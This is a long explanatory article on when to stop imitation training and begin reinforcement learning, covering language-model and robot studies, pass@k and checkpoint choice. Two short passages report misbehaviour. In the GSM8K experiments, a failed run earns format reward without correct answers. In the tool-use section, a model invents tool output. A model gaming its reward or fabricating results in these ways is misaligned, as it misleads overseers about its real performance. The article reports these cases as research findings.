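4. Average the scores for the smaller errors to get a coverage score, and those for the larger errors to get a reliability score. Low scores are good.
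5. Choose the checkpoint whose worse score is lowest.

For example, suppose the coverage and reliability scores are 0.1 and 0.7 at epoch 100, 0.3 and 0.3 at epoch 350, and 0.8 and 0 at epoch 800. The worse of the two scores is 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8 respectively, so the method chooses epoch 350, where it is lowest. On the threading task, the method did choose epoch 350, as did a similar rule that used pass@k from actual runs. On the other tasks, its choices were close to those based on actual runs.

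### How practice changed each checkpoint

Sun and colleagues then compared RL from the selected checkpoint with RL from the final one. The two checkpoints had similar pass@1, but the selected one had higher pass@k at large $k$. Starting from the selected checkpoint gave better results on all five tasks with DICE-RL, which leaves the copied policy fixed and trains a second network to correct its actions. This was true whether the policy had learned from 200 or 500 demonstrations. With OGPO, which retrains the whole policy, the selected checkpoint gave better results on four of the five tasks.

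The difference was largest on a harder version of the assembly task. After ordinary cloning on 500 demonstrations, pass@10 was below 10%, and DICE-RL's success rate stayed near zero throughout training. A modified form of cloning raised pass@10 to about 80%, and DICE-RL then reached a success rate above 80%. Pass@1 also rose before RL, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, but it shows that whether practice works can depend on the copying stage.

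The modification trains a second network to generate new camera images with matching actions, which make up half of the policy's training examples. Across the five main tasks, this prevented the late fall in pass@10, while pass@1 stayed the same or improved. An earlier method, which adds random variation to the demonstrated actions, also preserved coverage but lowered pass@1 on some tasks, probably because some of the altered actions no longer suited the image. The trade-off therefore seems to come from training too long on too few examples, and developers can reduce it.

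Coverage also helped when the robot was trained further by cloning its own successes. The team collected the same number of runs from each checkpoint, kept the successful ones, and trained a new policy on these and the original demonstrations. On the threading task, pass@1 was 37.1% with runs from the selected checkpoint and 32.1% with runs from the final one, probably because the selected checkpoint succeeded from a wider range of starting positions. In another test, a network trained to judge actions ranked pairs correctly 53.4% of the time with the selected checkpoint's runs and 52.1% with the final one's. Both are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the difference is weak evidence.

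The best checkpoint depends on how much practice will follow. Sun and colleagues also tried DICE-RL from much earlier checkpoints, at epoch 100 or 200, which had more coverage but a lower pass@1. These could fall behind the selected checkpoint at first, because a policy that seldom succeeds earns few rewards, but on some tasks they overtook it with enough practice. If no practice will follow, pass@1 is the obvious criterion. A balanced checkpoint is better for a moderate amount of practice, and an even earlier one may be better for a large amount, though the ranking of checkpoints also depended on the task.

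A test on a real robot gave a similar result for repeated attempts. The robot learned to push a T-shaped block from 680 human demonstrations, and the method selected the checkpoint from epoch 46 out of 200. This checkpoint beat the final one by 10% on pass@1 and 20% on pass@5, so the extra training made this robot less reliable as well as less varied. The test used only 20 starting positions, so the gap on pass@5 amounts to at most four of them. The team did not go on to train the real robot by RL.

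### When high fine-tuning scores mislead

Language-model developers face the same choice after SFT. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's score after SFT predicts its score after RL. They used over a million GPU-hours to train hundreds of models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on worked mathematics solutions and then by RL. In one set of experiments with Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, pass@1 after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL.

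Training repeatedly on a smaller set of examples was one reason. In one comparison, a model trained on more varied examples without repetition scored 5% lower after SFT than one trained on repeated examples, but 5.94% higher after RL. But for the same amount of computing, two passes through half the examples usually worked better than one pass through all of them, both before and after RL. A Mistral model's score after SFT improved for up to four passes, while its score after RL stopped improving after two.

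The choice of examples could make SFT scores misleading in the same way. Short solutions raised SFT scores quickly because they resembled what the model already wrote, but they often led to worse results after RL than solutions of mixed length.

Pass@64 after SFT was a much better guide. Kang and colleagues measured how well each predictor ranked the models, with 1 meaning that it put them in the same order as their scores after RL:

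| What varied between the models | Model | Ranking by pass@1 | Ranking by pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The loss on held-out examples also worked well when only the amount of training varied, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.90. The robot results seem to conflict with this because they used the average distance between the robot's actions and the demonstrator's, which does not penalise lost coverage. A language model's loss does, because it is based on log-probabilities. Held-out loss was not useful for comparing models trained on different kinds of examples, because each kind would need its own test data. All of the language-model results concern mathematics and one family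 of RL methods.

### When practice collapses

A poor starting point can do more harm than just slowing later practice. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen models to run Python code while solving mathematics problems. The demonstrations came from a larger OpenAI model, not from people. Before this training, the 30-billion-parameter model almost never used the tool, and its accuracy on a difficult mathematics test fell from 66% to 58% when the tool was available.

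SFT changed the model in three stages. At first it learned the form of tool calls but not how to use them well, so it made many pointless calls, wrote overlong answers and became less accurate. Later its calls produced useful results, and both pass@1 and pass@8 improved. Eventually it also copied incidental features of the teacher's answers, such as their length, and its performance levelled off or declined.

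Cheng and colleagues then started RL from one checkpoint in each stage, after 1, 8 and 16 epochs. Epoch 8 was the better starting point, as training from epochs 1 and 16 eventually collapsed. Training from epoch 1 failed because the model used the tool often but badly, and RL with a reward only for the final answer amplified its bad habits.

The failure from epoch 16 is more surprising because pass@1 was higher there than at epoch 8. The team linked it to a slight difference between the token probabilities computed by the program that generates the model's attempts and those computed by the program that calculates the training updates. This difference was about five times larger at epoch 16 than at epoch 8, which made the updates less accurate. So RL from a consistent policy can fail because training becomes unstable, even if the policy succeeds often enough to learn from.

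They propose choosing a checkpoint by pass@k and the length of the model's attempts, instead of by training loss. Their evidence comes from three checkpoints of one model, and the RL method mattered too. Training also collapsed when the team made four updates from each batch of attempts, and became stable when they made only one before collecting new attempts.

SFT on a single way of working can also damage other abilities. After training only on examples with tools, a smaller model's accuracy without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It imitated the tool by writing programs and making up their output. Adding ordinary text solutions to the training examples raised its accuracy without tools to 49%.

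### Does practice add anything new?

Pass@k may predict the results of RL so well because RL mostly turns occasional successes into regular ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current RL for language models does little else. They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During another RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

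RL therefore affected these language models much as prolonged copying affected the simulated robots, making them more reliable on some problems and less able to solve others. Yue and colleagues also found that, on one test, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that its RL-trained version could.

A base model may reach the right number by luck if it gets enough attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning for 25 school mathematics problems that the base model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. It had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The figure for the RL-trained model was 23 out of 25. Programming problems gave similar results, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

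Attempts to preserve variety did not remove the effect. Generating 32 answers per problem during RL instead of eight helped slightly, as did making the trained model's outputs more random, but the base model still did better at large $k$. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is odd because the penalty is meant to keep a model close to its starting point. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every $k$ tested.

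The loss at large $k$ can matter little to a user who asks only once. If a base model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is 92%. If RL lowers its chance to zero, pass@256 falls by 92 percentage points, but that user's chance of a correct answer falls by only one point. The loss matters more to someone who can check hundreds of answers automatically, or who wants to train the model further on hard problems.

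Other researchers dispute the wider claim that RL cannot take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Kang and colleagues call the question debatable and cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which argues that RL expands the range of problems a model can solve if training continues long enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for RL with a curriculum, in which the choice or order of tasks helps the model progress.

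A curriculum could help a model learn to solve a hard problem by letting it practise the parts separately. Suppose a problem has two parts, and a base model gets each part right one time in a thousand. It solves the whole problem once in a million attempts, so 1,000 attempts have only a 0.1% chance of including a success. But 1,000 attempts at a single part will probably include one. If practice raises the model's success rate to 90% on each part, it will solve the whole problem 81% of the time. This works only if the developer can separate the parts and reward them individually.

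Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledged that even random text would contain a correct solution after an enormous number of attempts, so they limited their claim to practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. They also limited it to current methods, leaving open whether much larger RL runs would overtake the base models. They suggested that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

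If they are right about ordinary RL runs, practice depends heavily on the first stage, which supplies nearly all the solutions that RL can reinforce. This agrees with the film-quotation experiments, in which RL made no progress from a starting rate of 0.00%. But RL converted only some of the available successes into reliable ones. Across six RL algorithms, the trained models' pass@1 stayed more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Developers could therefore gain from better practice methods as well as better demonstrations.

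RL can also reduce variety, so a model that has already practised may be a poor starting point for practice on harder tasks. Developers who alternate between examples and RL have reason to measure pass@k again before each round, even when pass@1 has improved.

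## When should copying stop and practice begin?

Choosing an SFT checkpoint only makes sense once a developer has settled the order of training, which several research groups have varied on language models. The developer has to decide how much human text to train a model on before it practises, and whether to follow that text with a separate round of worked examples. The evidence on the second question is quite different from the evidence on the first.

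### Practising after very little reading

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they ran RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL. During RL, the model received a reward for reaching the right final answer and a small one for formatting it correctly, but it was shown no worked solutions.

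After pretraining on 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems. RL raised this to about 18%. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule for using pretraining compute efficiently, would give a model of this size about 20 billion tokens, so practice helped after about a fifth of the recommended pretraining.

The waiting-time argument makes this less surprising. The team sampled 32 attempts at each question. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 48% of these groups of 32 contain at least one right answer, which is enough for RL to learn from. The true starting rate was probably lower, because the 2% comes from a test whose prompt included eight solved examples.

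RL from the early checkpoints was also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed under one random seed (the number that fixes a run's chance events) and succeeded under another, and the 18% comes from a seed that worked. In one failed run, the training reward rose almost exactly as it did in a successful run, but the reward on held-out questions stopped at about 0.1, the amount given for correct formatting alone. The model had learned to format its answers but not to get them right, and engineers who watched only the training reward would have missed this.

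By 10 billion tokens these failures had disappeared. On GSM8K, RL alone then matched SFT followed by RL, and beat SFT alone on pass@1. Practice could therefore replace worked examples when SFT used only one solution per question. It could not replace the full set of about 23 solutions per question. With that set, SFT followed by RL gave the best pass@1, and SFT alone gave the best pass@8 and pass@32.

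RL alone was weaker on MATH, a set of competition problems. It improved every reported checkpoint but stayed behind SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, which started from a higher score but gained no more from RL than the smaller one. The second was to add 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining, which helped much more and brought RL alone level with SFT. But the added text included over a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model had still learned from worked examples, during pretraining instead of in a separate round.

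Sampling more attempts was not a good substitute for better preparation. In a separate test on questions that a finished model seldom solved, RL with 64 attempts per question ended at about the same accuracy as RL with five, and usually needed more compute to reach it.

These experiments also offer evidence on whether practice adds anything new. When RL followed SFT, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly, much as Yue and colleagues had found. When RL started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both rose. Bansal and colleagues concluded that the loss of variety comes from doing SFT first, not from RL itself. That conclusion may be too strong, because SFT had already raised pass@32 a good deal before RL lowered it slightly, and from 10 billion tokens onwards the two routes ended at similar levels. The tests also stopped at 32 attempts, while some of the losses Yue and colleagues reported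 appeared only with hundreds.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Even if early practice works, more reading might be a better use of the same computing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. The models first learned to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. SFT then taught them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a line of play. The continuations in the SFT examples came from a pretrained chess model, not a person. Finally, the models practised on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move of the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

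The team used models with 20 million to 680 million parameters, ran RL on 8 to 11 checkpoints of each, and compared the results at equal total compute. When total compute was small, using nearly all of it for pretraining worked best, because RL from a weak checkpoint gained too little to make up for the lost pretraining. With more compute, further pretraining helped less and the best share for RL grew, rising from 5% to 32% for the smallest model.

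Shen and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for pass@1 after RL:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $C$ is the amount of compute used for RL, $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount, $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens. The function $f$ gives the success rate at the reference amount, and $g$ gives the slope, which is the improvement from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Models with a lower pretraining loss reached a higher success rate for the same amount of RL. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. The correlation between the slope and the logarithm of the number of tokens was 0.84.

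At least some RL is worth doing because the gains grow with the logarithm of the computing used for it. Suppose a checkpoint gains 10 percentage points from each tenfold increase in that computing. Doubling it then adds about 3 points, whether RL's share of the budget rises from 1% to 2% or from 16% to 32%. The later doubling takes 16% of the budget away from pretraining, compared with 1% for the earlier one.

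The team used the formula to simulate larger budgets and estimated that the best RL share was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. These percentages are specific to chess and to budgets measured in arithmetic operations rather than hours or money. The formula also describes only training before a model's results level off.

Pass@16, by contrast, hardly changed during RL except in the smallest models, and more pretraining often improved it more than RL did. This may be because of how RL changed the probabilities of individual moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves on other puzzles.

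The team repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. Checkpoints with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster. The earliest checkpoint had already trained on 10 billion tokens, and all of them went through SFT before RL.

### Do the two studies disagree?

These results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bansal and colleagues asked whether RL can improve an early checkpoint, and trained each run until it stopped improving. Shen and colleagues asked whether a developer with a fixed budget should stop pretraining that early. RL can improve a checkpoint at 4 billion tokens even if more pretraining would help more.

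The early RL runs could require considerable computing. If a run made 32 attempts at each of the 80,000 questions in the grade-school part of the training set, and repeated this for the ten passes that Bansal and colleagues list in their settings, the model would generate 25.6 million answers. At 200 tokens each, that is about 5 billion tokens, more than the 4 billion it had been pretrained on. The developer could have used the same computing to more than double the pretraining.

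Both groups also found that a better starting model ends up better after RL. In the mathematics experiments, a checkpoint's pass@k before RL predicted its pass@k after, as one would expect if coverage limits what practice can achieve. Even after the rise from 2% to 18%, the model still failed on about four problems in five.

The two studies still differ on how early is too early to start practice, and the task seems to account for much of the difference. Early RL helped on grade-school problems with short solutions, but helped less on competition problems. A weak model earns few rewards on chess puzzles that require several exact moves in a row and give no partial credit. Both studies tested models far smaller than today's leading systems. To decide when to start practice, a developer can measure how often a checkpoint succeeds on the practice tasks, which is more informative than the number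 of tokens it was trained on.

### Leaving out the worked examples

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known test of whether a separate round of examples is necessary. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by RL on problems with checkable answers, without any SFT. It gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning before its answer. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the model followed this format.

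According to DeepSeek's January 2025 paper, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during reinforcement learning, though no one showed it a worked solution after pretraining. Over the same training, the model began to write much longer solutions, check its own steps, and go back to try other approaches.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, though, and often mixed languages, such as English and Chinese, within one solution. The reward depended on the final answer and the format, so readable explanations received no extra reward. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers therefore began with SFT on thousands of long, readable solutions, some produced by prompting models and others taken from R1-Zero's output and cleaned up by human annotators. They also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

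| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), pass@1 | 71.0% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics), pass@1 | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions), pass@1 | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), pass@1 | 50.0% | 65.9% |

R1 did much better than R1-Zero at programming, somewhat better in mathematics, and slightly worse on science questions. The improvement can't all be due to the example answers, because R1 also went through a second, much larger round of SFT and a second round of RL. The later version of DeepSeek's paper, published in *Nature*, reports results for the intermediate steps. After only the first round of examples, the model followed instructions better than R1-Zero but did worse on the AIME, and RL then made up the loss. These results suggest that the first examples mainly taught the model how to communicate.

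The name "Zero" can mislead, because R1-Zero went without example answers only after pretraining. Its base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly human writing, which is 3,700 times as much as the earliest checkpoint in the GSM8K experiments. Text from the web includes textbooks, homework help and programmers' explanations, so the training data contained a huge number of examples of people working through problems. The base model also started with a score of 15.6% on a difficult competition, which gave RL plenty of successes to reinforce. R1-Zero therefore shows that a strong base model can skip the second part of the demonstration stage, the example answers, but it provides no evidence about whether a model can skip the first part, pretraining on human writing.

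### One after the other, or both at once?

If examples and practice both help, a developer could combine them in a single stage. Researchers have proposed many such "mixed-policy" methods. One, LUFFY, adds expert solutions to each group of the model's own attempts. ReLIFT alternates RL with SFT on problems the model cannot solve, and HPT uses SFT when every attempt at a problem fails and RL otherwise. Papers on these methods reported better results than the usual SFT followed by RL.

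Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of this apparent advantage to two software errors. One was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training programs split each batch of examples into smaller pieces and add up the changes computed from each piece before updating the model. When a particular memory-saving option was on, DeepSpeed used only the changes from the first piece. A model trained on batches split into eight pieces would have learned from only an eighth of the examples.

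The second error was in how the software computed averages. If one piece contained 100 answer tokens and another contained 900, the software should have averaged over all 1,000 tokens. Instead, it averaged each piece separately and then averaged the two results, so each token in the short piece counted nine times as much as a token in the long one.

The first error weakened only the SFT results used for comparison, because the mixed methods ran on different software that did not have it. Fixing both errors raised the average score of a Qwen mathematics model after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0 on six tests, and the DeepSpeed error accounted for most of the difference. An independent program without either error gave 53.8. Another mixed method, SRFT, had looked better than it was for a different reason. The SFT model it was compared with used a learning rate ten times lower than other groups used.

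With these faults corrected, the simple sequence won on mathematics:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of six mathematics tests | Llama-3.1-8B, average of five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

The gap was widest for Llama, which was pretrained on less mathematics than Qwen. After SFT, Llama began RL earning about 60% of the available reward. With the two mixed methods the team ran itself, it started near zero and never got above 30%. SFT had enabled Llama to produce the successes that RL needs, while much of the practice under the mixed methods consisted of failed attempts.

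Practice could also be short after good preparation. With a higher learning rate, the Qwen model still reached 55.6 after 50 steps of RL instead of 500. The whole sequence then took about 55% of the compute LUFFY used.

These results have limits. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT averaged 62.5 and SFT followed by RL averaged 59.9. Several of the mixed methods' scores come from their original papers, which used a different prompt format for Llama. Limozin and colleagues point out that nobody has tested these methods on a model that has already had proper SFT. Their main comparison includes no model trained by RL alone, so it supports separating examples from practice but doesn't show that every model needs the examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the worked solutions, so the SFT stage passed on abilities that DeepSeek-R1 had acquired partly through its own practice.

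A mixed method may still suit a developer who wants variety. Bansal and colleagues tried a simple one that averages an RL update and an SFT update at each training step. It had a higher pass@32 at every checkpoint than SFT followed by RL when both had one solution per question. But its pass@1 was lower than that of RL or SFT alone, so this result fits with the others, which mostly measured success on a single attempt.

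### Examples that only steady the practice

Worked examples can make practice more stable without making the final model better. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes a language model that answers questions by searching an archive of Wikipedia. At each step the model can search, store facts, or answer, and it must write its choice in a strict format that a program can execute.

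When the researchers trained this model with RL alone, it sometimes collapsed partway through and produced garbled commands that the program could not run. This never happened when they first fine-tuned it on 600 examples of correct procedure. But the examples did not improve the final result. After RL, the fine-tuned model answered 49.5% of questions correctly, averaged over seven tests, compared with 51.2% for the model without fine-tuning. Before RL, the fine-tuned model was also slightly behind, at 32.3% against 34.9%.

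The examples probably did not help more because they came from the model itself. The researchers let it attempt questions, then kept 600 attempts that followed the format and ended in a correct answer. Fine-tuning on these could make the model use the format more consistently, but could hardly teach it to answer questions it had never answered. Expert demonstrations of better searching might have had a larger effect. The model was also an "instruct" version, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, so even the direct route did not start from pretraining alone.

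The reward made a much bigger difference. The model reached 51.2% with a reward that gave partial credit for finding facts associated with correct answers, but 40.5% with a reward only for the final answer. For a task like this one, a developer might use a small set of examples to guard against collapse and put more effort into the reward.

### A stage between copying and practice

Reinforcement learning needs rewards, which many tasks don't supply. A website may accept a form without indicating whether the agent filled in every box correctly. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stage between imitation and reinforcement learning, in which a language model tries its own actions and learns from what happens next, without rewards.

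The method starts from recorded expert demonstrations. At each situation $s_i$, where the expert took action $a_i$, the current model proposes several alternative actions $a_i^j$. The researchers carry out each alternative in the environment and record the situation $s_i^j$ that follows. In a flight-booking task where the expert entered a valid date, the model might try an invalid one and get an error message that the demonstrations would never have shown. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, 21,031 expert actions and eight alternatives to each produced 189,279 records of an action and its result.

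Zhang and colleagues used these records in two ways. In "implicit world modelling", the model learns to predict the result of each action, by minimising

$$-\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta\big(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j\big)$$

The model first learns to predict the environment's response to an action, again through next-token prediction. It then learns to copy the expert's actions through ordinary cloning. A model trained this way can predict, to some extent, what a wrong action leads to, even though the demonstrations show only what the expert did.

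In "self-reflection", the model sees the results of both the expert's action and the alternatives, and writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's choice was better. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta\big(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i\big)$$

so that the model learns to produce the reasoning and then the expert's action. Suppose a customer wants a shirt for under $20, the expert clicks on a blue one at $15, and the model's alternative is a red one at $30. The explanation would mention that the red shirt exceeds the budget, a principle that also applies to other purchases. Plain cloning would only make the click on the blue shirt more likely.

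Both methods beat cloning in all eight environments and with all three models tested. The results for Llama-3.1-8B include these success rates:

| Task | Cloning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Planning trips (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Using realistic websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

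World modelling did best where actions had predictable results, as on the shopping site, and self-reflection did best on tasks with many constraints, such as planning a trip. The extra stage also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. With it, an eighth of the expert data was enough to beat cloning on all of the data in the shopping task, and half was enough in the household tasks.

Seeing the results of actions helped the model. When it explained the expert's actions without trying alternatives, its success rate on the shopping task fell to 25.0%, well below the rate for plain cloning. Such explanations can include invented facts, which training then reinforces.

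The team next applied the same RL procedure to models that had been prepared differently, on the household, shopping and question-answering tasks. Models given early experience ended with higher success rates than those that had only cloned the expert. The gap grew during RL on the household tasks, while on the other two it sometimes narrowed but never reversed. Models that went straight to RL did worst on all three tasks and trained unstably. This differs from the search-agent result, perhaps because these models started with much lower success rates. On the shopping task, none of the three models solved 1% of the problems before training, so RL had almost no successes to reinforce.

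Like DAgger, early experience exposes a model to the consequences of its own choices, but it doesn't require an expert to label the new situations, so nobody shows the model how to recover from them. Each alternative is also only one step away from the expert's path, so the records contain few situations that a model reaches after several mistakes. Self-reflection also assumes that the expert's action was better than the alternatives. With many alternatives per situation, some would have worked equally well, and the method gained less. Zhang and colleagues found that two to four alternatives worked best for self-reflection, while world modelling kept improving with more.

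The method also requires an environment, such as a simulated shop, where a wrong action does no lasting harm and the researchers can return to the same situation to try another. A real booking site is unsuitable because an agent that tries the "confirm" button may buy a ticket.

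## How has the sequence worked in robots and cars?

A robot that practises on real objects can't return to an earlier situation and try again, as an AI in a simulated shop can. If it drops a cup, somebody has to clear up the pieces and put out another. Every attempt also takes as long as the task itself and wears the machine. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues note in *RL Token* (2026) that a robot therefore often has only a few hours to improve.

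Preparing for a robot's practice attempts can take longer than the attempts themselves. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), from Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, describes a robot practising how to plug in an Ethernet cable. Training took two hours, but only 15 minutes of that produced robot data. Resets and other overhead took up the rest.

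Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *SOE*, warn that adding random variation to a robot's movements can also damage its hardware, and that the resulting jerky motions are seldom useful. Their method learns from demonstrations to compress the robot's observations into a few numbers that keep the information needed to choose an action. It then varies those numbers instead of the motor commands, which keeps the robot close to movements that suit the task. After one round of practice and retraining, the success rate on real tasks rose by an average of 50.8% relative to the starting policy, a gain that would take a robot from 40% to about 60%.

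A robot also has to work fast enough to be useful. Roboticists measure speed and reliability together as throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. A robot that spends three minutes on each shirt and succeeds 90% of the time folds 18 shirts an hour. One that takes 90 seconds and succeeds 80% of the time folds 32, but it fails on eight an hour instead of two. The higher throughput is probably worth the extra failures when folding laundry, but not when handling wine glasses, which can break.

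### Demonstrations, coaching and practice in one pipeline

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method for combining demonstrations, human corrections and practice. They used it to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. In the experiments it controlled two arms and received images from three cameras. Training works as follows:

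1. Engineers start from a model already trained on images and text, and train it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. They fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
3. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts an operator watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.
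4. Engineers train a second network, the value function, on all the data for the task. It predicts how many steps remain until the task is done.
5. They use these predictions to label the actions in the data as good or bad, and retrain the VLA on all of them with the labels attached.

The last three steps can repeat. Each time, training restarts from the pretrained VLA, because Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent the model from drifting over several rounds.

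The reward is −1 for every step before the end, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails. The value $V(o)$ of an observation $o$ is the total reward that the network expects from there on, so for an attempt that is going well it is minus the number of steps remaining. The "advantage" of what the robot did over the next $N$ steps is

$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

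Suppose the value function predicts 300 more steps for a half-folded shirt. One second later, after 50 steps, it predicts 230. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50. If a sleeve had slipped and the prediction had risen to 320, the advantage would have been −70.

Engineers compare each advantage with a threshold for the task, then add the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the VLA's input during training. When the robot is at work, the VLA's input always contains the positive label. The VLA can therefore learn from clumsy attempts without reproducing them.

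The value function also helps find the cause of a failure. A robot may pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at a bad angle and fail only later, when fitting it into the machine. A good value function lowers its estimate at the bad grip, so the label marks the action that caused the failure.

Amin and colleagues always give corrections the positive label, assuming that operators correct well. Corrections show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes, much as DAgger does, and reveal solutions it might not find alone. But the researchers don't expect corrections to be enough. Taking over disrupts the task, and even expert operators vary in quality. Subtle improvements, such as working faster, are also hard to teach through corrections, so the researchers leave those to practice.

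### What practice changed

Physical Intelligence tested the method on its own robots, and human raters judged each attempt against several quality criteria. The table compares the final models with versions that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations but had not yet practised.

| Task | Time limit | Change after practice | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up by about half; success already near its maximum | Above 90% |
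| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved | Below 90% |
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved | Above 90% |
| Assembling and stacking boxes | 600 seconds | Throughput about doubled after two rounds | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

Much of the gain came from speed. If the failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, the success rate rises from 80% to 90%, which increases throughput by only an eighth. To double throughput, the robot would also have to make attempts about 1.8 times as fast.

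Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π*0.6* (2025), reports a larger improvement than the paper does. It says on-robot experience more than doubled the success rate for espresso, as well as throughput. With a final rate above 90%, the starting rate would have been at most 50%, and failures would have fallen at least fivefold. The paper reports that failures halved, which implies a starting rate of about 80% or more. The two probably use different starting models, and the paper is clearer about what it compares.

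In the easy laundry task, robots improved through practice without an operator taking over to correct them. The team ran two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots. The first round raised success above 90%, and the second mainly increased speed. Demonstrations had already taught the robot to fold these garments reliably, so the second round would have added little for an owner who didn't need faster folding.

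Practice does not always help straight away. The box-assembly team collected 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Throughput fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level after the second.

Amin and colleagues also tested whether practice could remove one specific error. They laid out an orange T-shirt in a position that often led the demonstration-trained policy to fold it collar down, and counted only collar-up folds as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The test used one shirt and one starting position, so it provides little evidence of how well the fix carries over to other clothes.

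The learning method mattered as much as the data. Amin and colleagues used the same T-shirt-and-shorts data to train with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, and with a method that gives more weight to copying actions that turned out better than expected. Neither improved much on the starting policy. The second method reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot worked much more slowly.

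RECAP still takes a good deal of human work, since people label the outcomes, reset the scene and supply corrections. It also explores very little, as new behaviour comes from chance variation in the policy and from operators taking over. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable when the copied policy already acts sensibly.

### A model that estimates its own progress

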